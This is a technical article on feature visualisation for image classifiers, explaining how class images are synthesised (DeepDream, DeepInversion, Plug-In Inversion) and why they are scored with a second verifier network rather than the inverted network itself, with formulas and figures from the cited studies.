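# Testing feature visualisations with a second, verifier network

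## How an image is made from a fixed classifier

Feature visualisation is a set of methods for finding out what a trained neural network has learned by making inputs that produce a strong response in a chosen part of it. When that part is the output for one class, the result is a synthetic image (or short video) that the network classifies as, say, a volcano. Researchers use such images to look for mistakes in what a network has learned. In an early example, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented images of dumbbells made from a classifier the researchers had built, and the dumbbells had arms attached. They guessed that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it.

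Judging images by eye is slow and leaves room for wishful interpretation, so researchers also use numerical scores. The inverted network is the network whose weights stay fixed while the image changes, and the target class is the class that the image should show. The own score is the share of synthesised images that the inverted network assigns to the target class. Since the procedure aims for this result, a high own score is weak evidence of anything else. Many studies therefore pass the images to a verifier, a second trained network, and report the verifier score, which is the share of images that the verifier assigns to the target class. How to interpret these scores depends a good deal on how the images are made and what information besides the target class is used to make them.

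### Scores, probabilities and accuracy

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and puts out one number per class. Many of the classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, so their output is a list of 1,000 numbers. These raw outputs are the logits, or class scores. A logit can take any value, and the softmax function converts the whole list into probabilities that add up to one:

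$$p(y=j\mid x)=\frac{\exp(l_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(l_k)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $l_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that prediction matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) inverts a ResNet-50 with a top-1 accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet. Verifiers are usually about as accurate as this. They misclassify a fair number of real photographs, so a verifier score somewhat below 100% doesn't prove that an image is bad.

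Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a single image, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which describes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

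### From noise to a picture

Synthesis works like training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) kept the weights at their trained values and used backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

The procedure starts from an image without content, such as the random noise Yin and colleagues used, with every pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network returns logits for this image, and the program uses them to compute a loss for the target class. Backpropagation through all the layers then gives, for each colour value of each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the target class's score. The program changes every value slightly in that direction, feeds the altered image back in and repeats the cycle,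 typically thousands of times. For ImageNet classes, Yin and colleagues used 20,000 updates, which took two hours on eight graphics processors for a batch of 1,216 images. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which applies the method to classifiers of tissue samples, used 8,192. For a video classifier, the program updates the pixels of all the frames together.

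The general name for this is activation maximisation. Simonyan and colleagues credit the idea to a 2009 report by Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who had applied it to networks trained without labels. In a classifier trained with labels, each output belongs to a named class, so it is obvious which one to maximise.

The image can be optimised for either the logit or the probability of the chosen class. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit, because softmax probabilities depend on all the logits. An image can reach a high probability for "volcano" by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, even if little in it looks like a volcano. When they tried probabilities, the images were less distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from logits but were less sure why. They suggested that it may simply be harder to optimise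 through the softmax function. The tissue study also chose logits. Yin and colleagues, however, give cross-entropy, which is calculated from the probability, as their example of a classification loss.

Their statement of the objective covers most of the methods in use:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\ \mathcal{L}(\hat{x},y)+\mathcal{R}(\hat{x})$$

The image under construction is $\hat{x}$ and the target class is $y$. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is the classification loss, which falls as the network's confidence in the target class increases. The second, $\mathcal{R}$, is the regulariser, which penalises images that do not look like natural ones. Some papers instead maximise a score minus the penalty, which is equivalent.

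### Total variation, L2 and DeepDream

Without the regulariser, the loss still falls and the network assigns the image to the target class, but a person sees little except fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of this noise to layers that skip or pool pixels, because these layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also note that the noise resembles adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports that plain optimisation often gives high-frequency artefacts of this kind. When Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and optimised the image for "banana", the result was poor until they required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels.

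Their technique became known as DeepDream, and the name now covers two procedures. In the better-known one, the program starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already responds to, so that clouds turn into birds. In comparisons of class images, "DeepDream" means synthesis from noise towards a target class with two simple penalties, and that is the sense in which Yin and colleagues use it as a baseline:

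$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x})=a\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat{x})+b\,\|\hat{x}\|_2$$

The researcher picks the weights $a$ and $b$. The L2 term, $\|\hat{x}\|_2$, grows with the size of the pixel values and stops them from running off to extremes. The total-variation term, TV, adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours. For an image with one colour channel, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, write it as

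$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the rows and columns. A patch of even colour costs nothing, while static is expensive because nearly every pixel differs from the next. The exponent matters in practice. With $\beta=1$, Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their images. With $\beta=2$ the spikes went away, but the picture looked washed out, since the penalty now fell harder on sharp edges. Real objects have sharp edges, so any penalty of this type removes some true detail along with the noise.

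Both terms remain in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines them with random transformations of the image at each step, which suppress patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. The two terms are still weak constraints, because an image can be smooth and have moderate colours without looking like anything.

### The batch-normalisation penalty

Yin and colleagues found a stronger constraint already stored inside most convolutional networks, the dominant type of image classifier at the time. It comes from batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced to speed up training. A batch-normalisation layer takes the activations (the network's intermediate values), subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. During training, the mean and variance come from the current small batch of images. After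 training, this would make the prediction for one photograph depend on the others in its batch, so the finished network uses fixed values estimated over the training data, commonly as running averages.

A trained network thus carries with it, layer by layer, a summary of how its activations behaved on real photographs. DeepInversion, the method of Yin and colleagues, penalises synthesised images whose activations behave differently:

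$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})=\sum_{l}\left\|\mu_l(\hat{x})-\mathbb{E}(\mu_l(x)\mid\mathcal{X})\right\|_2+\sum_{l}\left\|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\mathbb{E}(\sigma_l^2(x)\mid\mathcal{X})\right\|_2$$

In this formula, $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the mean and variance of each channel in layer $l$, computed over the batch of synthesised images. Computing the expected values over the training set $\mathcal{X}$ would normally require the training photographs. DeepInversion instead uses the running mean and variance stored in the corresponding batch-normalisation layer, so it needs only the network. The full regulariser is $\mathcal{R}_{\text{prior}}+\alpha_{\text{f}}\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{feature}}$, which keeps the total-variation and L2 terms and adds the weight $\alpha_{\text{f}}$.

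The formula compares batches, so a single odd image can avoid being penalised if the others offset it, and the result depends on how many images the researcher optimises together. The stored averages cover all the training classes at once, so they describe photographs in general. Anything specific to volcanoes or dumbbells has to come from the classification loss.

Yin and colleagues built the method to train new networks without the original data, and they used this task to measure how much each term contributes. They inverted a ResNet-34 with 95.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the synthesised images alone. With images made from the classification loss only, the ResNet-18 reached 13.61% accuracy on real images, barely above chance. Adding the total-variation and L2 terms raised this to 29.98%, and adding the batch-normalisation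 penalty raised it to 91.43%. Other ImageNet classifiers also correctly classify DeepInversion's images far more often than DeepDream's.

The penalty needs batch-normalisation layers, which vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, generally lack. In 2023 Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced an alternative, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. It splits the image into spatial frequencies, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average over natural photographs, and optimises only the phase, which governs where edges and shapes fall. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, returned to matching activations. They found that activations often do not follow the bell curve that a mean and a variance describe, so their method matches the whole distribution to that of real reference photographs. It works on transformers,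 but the photographs have to be available. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make the picture while the classifier stays frozen. Images from a generator look realistic almost by construction, but Fel and colleagues object that in earlier methods of this type nobody can separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's.

### Four procedures with overlapping names

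The vocabulary in this field is a mess. Görgün and colleagues reserve "model inversion" for images of classes and use "feature visualisation" for images of any part of a network. Olah and colleagues use "model inversion" for the recovery of an image from its activations, and security researchers mean an attack on privacy. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, offer a way to sort out most of this, because they write the procedures as one optimisation with different losses. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of activations that image $x$ produces in some layer. To maximise chosen activations, they minimise

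$$-\frac{1}{Z}\langle\Phi(x),\Phi_0\rangle$$

where $\Phi_0$ marks the activations to be raised and $Z$ is a scaling constant.

If $\Phi_0$ picks out a single logit, the procedure is the class visualisation discussed above. Each image has a target class by definition, so a verifier trained on the same classes can check it.

If $\Phi_0$ selects a unit in a hidden layer, the same formula gives a picture of whatever excites that unit. Hidden units have no labels. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies, so no verifier answer would be correct for it. The verifier score for a hidden unit is undefined unless somebody first decides what the unit represents.

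Reconstruction uses a different loss. The researcher takes a real photograph $x_0$, records its activations $\Phi_0=\Phi(x_0)$, and looks for an image that reproduces them:

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}$$

Reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations is meant to show what information the layer keeps. In their 2014 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi made five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from its 1,000 logits, all practically equivalent to the network. A verifier could test whether a reconstruction still shows the photograph's original class, but the distance in the formula is a more direct test because the optimisation targets a list of activations rather than a class.

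The privacy attack dates from 2015, when Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradient descent on the input to obtain images of the classes a network had learned. In a face-recognition network each class is a person, so a good class image may reveal what somebody in the private training data looks like. The target class is the person's identity, and researchers check the image with a second network, whose score they call attack accuracy. Unlike an interpretability researcher, the attacker succeeds by obtaining a recognisable likeness, whether or not it shows which features the network relies on.

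### Inception Score and FID

Studies of synthesised images often report two further numbers, both borrowed from research on image generators. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, defined the Inception Score as

$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the set of class probabilities that a network called Inception gives to image $x$, $p(y)$ is the average of those probabilities over all the images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The score is high when Inception gives each image a confident label and the labels vary across the set. Yin and colleagues report 60.6 for DeepInversion on ImageNet against 6.2 for DeepDream, while BigGAN, a generator trained on real photographs, scored 178.0. Inception acts here much as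 a verifier does, with one large difference: the formula contains no target class. If every intended volcano came out as a convincing teapot and every teapot as a volcano, the Inception Score would be none the worse.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, brings in real images for comparison. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, defined it by

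$$d^2=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

with $m$ and $C$ the mean and covariance of the activations that synthesised images produce in a late layer of Inception, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ the same quantities for real images. A low FID means that the two sets of images produce similar activations on average. Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces in six ways, including blur, noise and black rectangles, and FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way.

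FID values from different papers are often not comparable. Görgün and colleagues, for instance, compute theirs from a ResNet-50 instead of Inception. FID also favours some synthesis methods over others. It measures differences in the mean and covariance of activations, and DeepInversion's penalty reduces differences in their mean and variance, though usually in another network. A good FID for such a method therefore partly reflects successful optimisation of the penalty.

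## Recognition by the inverted network and by a second network

The own score and the verifier score come from the same arithmetic, applied to two different networks.

### The two scores as formulas

Suppose a researcher has synthesised $N$ inputs $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_N$ with target classes $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Let $f_j(x)$ be the logit of class $j$ in the inverted network and $g_j(x)$ the same logit in the verifier. The own score $S_f$ and the verifier score $S_g$ are

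$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j f_j(\hat{x}_i)=y_i\right],\qquad S_g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j g_j(\hat{x}_i)=y_i\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the largest logit belongs to the target class and 0 otherwise. This is the top-1 version. The top-5 version is more lenient and forgives a verifier for mixing up two breeds of spaniel. A third version drops the counting and averages the probability that the verifier gives to the target:

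$$P_g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_g(y_i\mid\hat{x}_i)$$

Mean probability ($P_g$) and top-1 ($S_g$) can disagree badly. If, for every image, the verifier gives the target 0.4 and every other class less, $S_g$ is 100% and $P_g$ is 40%. If it gives the target 0.45 and another class 0.5 each time, $S_g$ is zero and $P_g$ is 45%. Mean probability also depends on how confident a verifier generally is, so it is awkward for comparing verifiers.

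The gap $S_f-S_g$ is the part of the inverted network's success that does not carry over to the verifier. When $S_f$ is 100%, as it usually is, the gap equals the verifier's miss rate and adds no information. The gap is useful when $S_f$ is well below 100%, because some of the verifier's misses may then come from images that the optimiser never finished.

Each of these scores is an average over a sample, so a score $S$ measured on $N$ images has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{S(1-S)/N}$. For a score of 90% on 84 images, that is about 3.3 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between methods could easily be due to chance.

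Papers also use different names for these scores. Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, call the own score "Inversion Accuracy". That name sounds a lot like "attack accuracy", which is a verifier score in the privacy literature.

### Why the own score is nearly always 100%

An image counts as a hit once the target class's probability exceeds one half, because no other class can then be more probable. A probability of one half corresponds to a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2\approx0.693$, and optimisers routinely reduce the loss to hundreds of times below that.

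The same reasoning gives a bound for a whole batch. Every miss contributes at least $\ln 2$ to the total loss, so if the average loss is $\bar{L}$, then

$$\text{number of misses}\le\frac{N\bar{L}}{\ln 2}$$

This makes it possible to work out the own score from a training log that reports only the loss. Yin and colleagues published their DeepInversion code with several such logs, and uithub, a site that displays code repositories as plain text, carries a copy. In one run the program inverts a ResNet-50 to make 84 images and checks them every 100 steps with MobileNet-V2, a small classifier designed for phones. These are some of the readings:

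| Step | Average loss on ResNet-50 | Batch-normalisation penalty | Share MobileNet-V2 recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0070 | 76.1 | 7.1% |
| 200 | 0.0031 | 58.8 | 40.5% |
| 300 | 0.0016 | 50.2 | 76.2% |
| 600 | 0.0015 | 38.2 | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 30.3 | 82.1% |
| 1,300 | 0.0009 | 23.1 | 91.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.0006 | 16.3 | 96.4% |

At step 100 the bound allows at most 0.84 misses, so ResNet-50 already recognised all 84 images (strictly, the randomly shifted and flipped copies on which the program computes the loss). MobileNet-V2, the verifier, recognised six. Over the next 1,900 steps the verifier's score rose to 81 out of 84, while ResNet-50's score could not rise further. A researcher who stopped at step 100 and reported only ResNet-50's score would have reported a perfect result for images that the verifier mostly failed to recognise.

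The batch-normalisation penalty did fall over those 1,900 steps. One run cannot prove that this raised the verifier score, though that explanation fits the comparison with DeepDream below. The 96.4% is probably also higher than typical, because by default the program uses about forty hand-picked classes, which a comment in the code describes as good for a particular version of ResNet-50.

The scores of two networks are comparable only if both receive the same pixels. In another run logged on uithub, the program averages each two-by-two block of pixels for the first 2,000 steps before passing the image to ResNet-50, while the verifier, MobileNet-V2, receives the image at full size. At step 2,000, the loss on ResNet-50 was below 0.001, but MobileNet-V2 recognised 8.3% of the images. It recognised 64.3% a hundred steps after the averaging stopped, and 98.8% by the end. The verifier's score was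 probably low at first because averaging cancels out fine noise, so the loss on ResNet-50 can fall without the noise being removed, but the verifier receives all of it.

Like any measure, the own score stops being informative when a method optimises it. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) met this problem in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, when they compared their method of reconstructing photographs with an older one by Dosovitskiy and Brox. LPIPS, which uses a network's activations to measure how different two images look, gave the older method a slightly better score (0.3092 against 0.3138, where lower is better). But a small panel of four people, who compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the originals, preferred the newer method 87.5% of the time. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the older method's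 training, which minimises a loss very similar to LPIPS.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found that an image can be meaningless to people and still get a high score from the network used to generate it. They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures.

Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. For each class, the program stores the image that has received the highest probability so far. It picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the altered image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image. The network was a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with a top-1 accuracy of 57.4%.

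Nguyen and colleagues encoded images for the algorithm in two ways. In the first, each pixel mutates independently, and the images look like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, but for 45 classes AlexNet recognised static as the class with at least 99% confidence. In the second, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated motifs. These images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

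For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through the network. The median confidence was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for the photographs the network classified correctly, so the typical patterned image received about as much confidence as a photograph that the network gets right. A person would not name the class without knowing the label, but can often see the connection once they know it, such as an orange shape on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball.

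They also repeated the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues, but maximised the probability instead of the logit. Without a regulariser, the images reached 99.99% confidence and were mostly unrecognisable. With an L2 penalty, the average confidence fell to 98.6% and the images became easier to recognise. With slower optimisation and stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, and some of the images were clearer still. Here the inverted network's own score, measured as mean probability, fell as the images became easier to recognise, so choosing a regulariser by this score would have meant using none.

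Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each class given an image, and so divides the whole space of possible images among its classes. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. An image can lie far from all of them and still be deep inside the region that the network assigns to "starfish", where confidence is high. A model that also estimated $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could flag such an input as strange, but an ordinary classifier does not estimate this. The regularisers described earlier are in effect crude substitutes for that estimate.

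Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by adding a class for fooling images to the training data, retraining the network and running the evolution again. Fifteen rounds of this did not help a classifier of handwritten digits. For an ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned the fooling class to 45 of 70 images from PicBreeder, a website where people evolve recognisable pictures with the same kind of pattern generator. It had apparently learned to detect the style, so as a verifier it would reject both good and bad images in that style.

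### Fooling images on a second network

Nguyen and colleagues then ran something close to a verifier test. They evolved 1,000 patterned images on each of two networks and passed each set to the other. The result they report is agreement, the share of images to which both networks give the same top label:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j f_j(\hat{x}_i)=\arg\max_j g_j(\hat{x}_i)\right]$$

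The agreement rate $A$ is not quite the verifier score $S_g$, because the two networks can agree on a label that was never the target. But when the inverted network assigns an image to the target, the verifier agrees with it exactly when the verifier also chooses the target, so $A$ and $S_g$ can differ by at most $1-S_f$. The own score $S_f$ in this experiment was probably some way below 100%, since evolution did poorly on the many ImageNet classes of dogs and cats, possibly because an image that scores high for one breed tends to score high for related breeds too, and the softmax function then splits the probability among them. The agreement figures are best read as approximate verifier scores.

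When the two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, they agreed on 64.4% of the images on average. Agreement was much lower when the architectures differed. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a more accurate network of the period, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet.

These results partly support the verifier test. A second network of a different design rejected roughly four in five images that had fooled the inverted network, whereas a retrained copy of the inverted network would have accepted almost two thirds. But the second network still accepted nearly one in five, when random labelling would match about one in a thousand. The two networks may share sensible cues, such as the colour of a starfish, or non-robust features, which predict a class but mean nothing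 to people. Either way, a single accepted image is weak evidence that it shows anything.

Confidence separates the cases somewhat better than the label does. In the same-architecture pair, both networks gave the shared label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet images. Among images with a shared label, the network used for the evolution was more confident 96.6% of the time. A researcher could therefore remove most of these false positives by requiring high confidence from the verifier, but most photographs would fail too, because AlexNet's median confidence on photographs is only 60.3%.

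Networks included in the optimisation can no longer serve as independent verifiers, because their confidence is part of the score being optimised. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three different architectures. After 4,000 generations, they had fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%. An average that high requires each network to give the intended class a probability of at least 0.7, so all three ranked it first.

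Yin and colleagues do the reverse in a variant called Adaptive DeepInversion, which gets more varied images by adding a term that rewards disagreement between the inverted network and a second network. In the log on uithub, the second network, a ResNet-18, recognises 10.7% of the finished images, while the loss on the inverted ResNet-50 is below 0.0001. In the otherwise matching run without the extra term, MobileNet-V2 recognised 98.8%. The variant's images can still make sense. For the class "hand-held computer", it produced devices with hands around them. But the second network's score has no value as a test when the optimiser had access to that network's output, whether it rewarded agreement or disagreement.

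### Counterfeits from a trained generator

Recent work on small classifiers suggests that the problem is not limited to older networks like AlexNet. Suhail and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, so that a fixed classifier would give its images the intended labels. They used four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For their analysis they trained the generator to an own score above 95%, and they describe the results as "unlike anything the model was trained on".

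Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, pushed the confidence higher. The earlier generator received a soft mixture of classes as its instruction, and its training matched the classifier's output to that mixture. The later one receives a one-hot vector, with 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest, and the classifier's output has to match that. The training loss combines four terms:

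$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Inv}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cosine}}+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Ortho}}$$

The last two push the generated images apart so that they do not all look alike. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the instruction $P$ and the classifier's output $Q$. With a one-hot $P$ the divergence simplifies:

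$$\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}=-\log Q(y)$$

This is the cross-entropy again, so the first two terms both push the target probability towards one, and neither requires the image to look like anything recognisable. The classifiers gave the counterfeits near-perfect confidence, although the images are plainly unlike the training data.

Suhail and Sethi take this as a warning against trusting confidence in safety-critical systems, and their evidence supports that. It is less informative about verifiers, because they did not run the counterfeits through a second classifier. Nobody knows how many would pass the test that most of the AlexNet images failed. The datasets also have only ten classes each, which makes an accidental match far more likely than on ImageNet.

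### DeepInversion on four other networks

Yin and colleagues did run the test, and their result is the clearest demonstration of why it is needed. They wanted to know whether images made from one network "overfit" to it, that is, whether the images work only there. They synthesised ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, once with DeepDream and once with DeepInversion. Then they recorded top-1 accuracy on the inverted network and on four other classifiers trained on ImageNet:

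| Network | DeepDream images | DeepInversion images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (inverted) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.0% | 94.4% | 66.4 |
| Inception-V3 | 27.6% | 92.7% | 65.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 13.9% | 90.9% | 77.0 |
| VGG-11 | 6.7% | 80.1% | 73.4 |

The two methods tie when the inverted network scores the images, but they differ by at least 65 percentage points when any of the four verifiers does. Yin and colleagues do not report how many images these percentages are based on, but noise could not explain differences this large at any plausible sample size.

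The verifiers rank in the same order in both columns. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the inverted network, recognises the most images, and VGG-11, an older design, recognises the fewest. So the score depends on the verifier as well as on the images. For DeepInversion, the gap is 5.6 points with ResNet-18 and 19.9 with VGG-11. DeepInversion still scores higher than DeepDream with every verifier.

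### Chance, a weaker method and real photographs

A verifier score of 28% might be dismal or impressive, depending on what one compares it with.

The minimum baseline for the verifier's accuracy is chance. If the $K$ classes are equally common among the targets, labels unrelated to the images match the target $1/K$ of the time on average, which is 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10. This holds even for a verifier that gives every image the same label, as a network may well do with noise. It does not hold when some classes are more common than others. If half the images have "volcano" as their target, a verifier that always outputs "volcano" scores 50%. Shuffling the targets among the images and scoring again gives the chance level for any mix of classes.

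However, beating chance on ImageNet is a weak claim. ResNet-18 recognises DeepDream's images, which DeepInversion was meant to improve on, 280 times as often as chance. The fooling images of 2014 also beat chance by a factor of about 200. The second comparison should therefore be with a simple method run on the same network and scored by the same verifier. Ideally, its images would be made from the classification loss alone, to show how much transfers without any regulariser. The table above has no such row, and DeepDream is the closest it offers. That version appears to be a reimplementation by Yin and colleagues, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap somewhat. With DeepDream as the baseline, a new method that scored 30% on ResNet-18 would be almost no improvement.

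The third comparison is with the verifier's accuracy on real photographs, because a verifier makes mistakes on those too. Yin and colleagues report 69.8% for ResNet-18, and DeepDream's 28.0% is about two fifths of that. They do not give this figure for the other three verifiers, which makes those verifiers' scores harder to interpret. VGG-11's lower score for DeepInversion could mean that the images transfer badly to a different architecture, or that VGG-11 is worse at recognising anything.

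DeepInversion's 94.4% on ResNet-18 does something odd to this comparison. It is 24.6 points higher than the network's accuracy on photographs.

### Why a network recognises synthetic images more often than photographs

The synthetic volcanoes are recognised more often than real ones because they include no hard cases, so the higher rate does not show that they are more like volcanoes. A person labelled each photograph in the test set, regardless of whether a network could recognise it, and the object may be small, half hidden or seen from behind. A synthetic image starts from the label, and an optimiser adjusts it for thousands of steps until a network assigns that label with full confidence. The inverted network, ResNet-50, also recognises synthetic images more often, at 100% of the images made from it compared with 76.1% of photographs.

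One can correct for part of this by considering only the photographs that ResNet-50 gets right. ResNet-18 would do better on those than on the full set, but there is a limit to how much better:

$$P(\text{ResNet-18 right}\mid\text{ResNet-50 right})\le\frac{69.8}{76.1}\approx91.7\%$$

ResNet-18 would reach this limit only if ResNet-50 correctly classified every photograph that ResNet-18 does, which is unlikely. ResNet-18's accuracy on DeepInversion's images is above even this limit, so they are easier for it than photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The absence of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong therefore does not fully explain why ResNet-18 does better on DeepInversion's images than on photographs in general.

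The rest probably comes from what the images look like. Yin and colleagues note that their method keeps the features that define a class, such as detailed bear heads or the colour and pattern of a penguin's plumage, and simplifies most of the background to green for grass or blue for ocean. They suggest that this happens because a classifier retains only what helps it to classify, though they also consider the random starting noise as a cause. Either way, the images show all the typical features and little else, like illustrations in a children's encyclopaedia. The backgrounds that remain also tend to fit the class, with clouds around a balloon and water around a catamaran, which may also help the verifier.

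Exaggeration can add to the effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that many of their images repeated one motif, and that AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly when they deleted some of the copies. An image of a remote control with far more buttons than a real one can therefore score higher than any photograph, even though people wouldn't find it more realistic.

Synthetic images can score higher than photographs without being recognisable. The patterned fooling images had a median confidence of 88.11% on AlexNet, against 60.3% for photographs. AlexNet was the network used to make them, and high confidence is much harder to obtain from a separate verifier. Still, the result rules out treating real-image accuracy as a ceiling that only excellent images can reach. Real-image accuracy measures how often the verifier recognises ordinary, unselected photographs. A more demanding comparison would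 use photographs that the inverted network classifies as confidently as the synthetic images. If the verifier recognised both sets equally often, the synthetic images' surplus would come from selecting easy images. A remaining difference would point to something in how the optimiser produces the images.

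## Comparing visualisation methods with several verifiers

Anyone who proposes a new visualisation method has to show that it beats the older ones. DeepInversion's lead over DeepDream was so large that any of the four verifiers would have shown it. In some later comparisons, the results are closer, and the choice of verifier affects the margin and sometimes the winner.

### An average over many classifiers

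DeepInversion needs batch-normalisation layers, and its penalties need fresh weights for each network. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, wanted a method that works on any classifier without retuning. They dropped the regulariser and altered the image during the optimisation instead. The program starts with a patch one eighth as wide as the final image. In each of seven stages it enlarges the patch, surrounds it with random noise and optimises the result for 400 steps, so that the object forms in the middle and the detail comes later. At every step it also shifts the image slightly and changes its colours at random:

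$$\text{ColorShift}(x)=\sigma x-\mu$$

For each colour channel, $\mu$ lies between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ between $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ and $e\approx2.72$. The loss is the average cross-entropy over up to 32 recoloured copies. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that this forces the optimiser to find meaningful shapes, because an image that depends on one exact set of colours gets a high loss.

They tested the method on two networks that lack batch normalisation: ViT B-32, a vision transformer, and ResMLP 36, which is built mainly from plain fully connected layers. From each network they made one image per ImageNet class, once with Plug-In Inversion and once with DeepDream. A mixed group of pretrained classifiers then labelled the images:

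| Inverted network | Method | Mean top-1 | Mean top-5 | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% | 28.17 |
| ViT B-32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 49.6% | 2.72 |
| ResMLP 36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% | 6.79 |
| ResMLP 36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 61.3% | 3.27 |

When the transformer (ViT) was inverted, every other classifier recognised more of the Plug-In images than of the DeepDream images. The ViT itself recognised all the images from both methods. If the averages include it, they slightly understate the difference. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the best penalty weights vary wildly between networks. This is a fair criticism of older methods, but badly chosen weights could therefore explain part of DeepDream's 35.2%.

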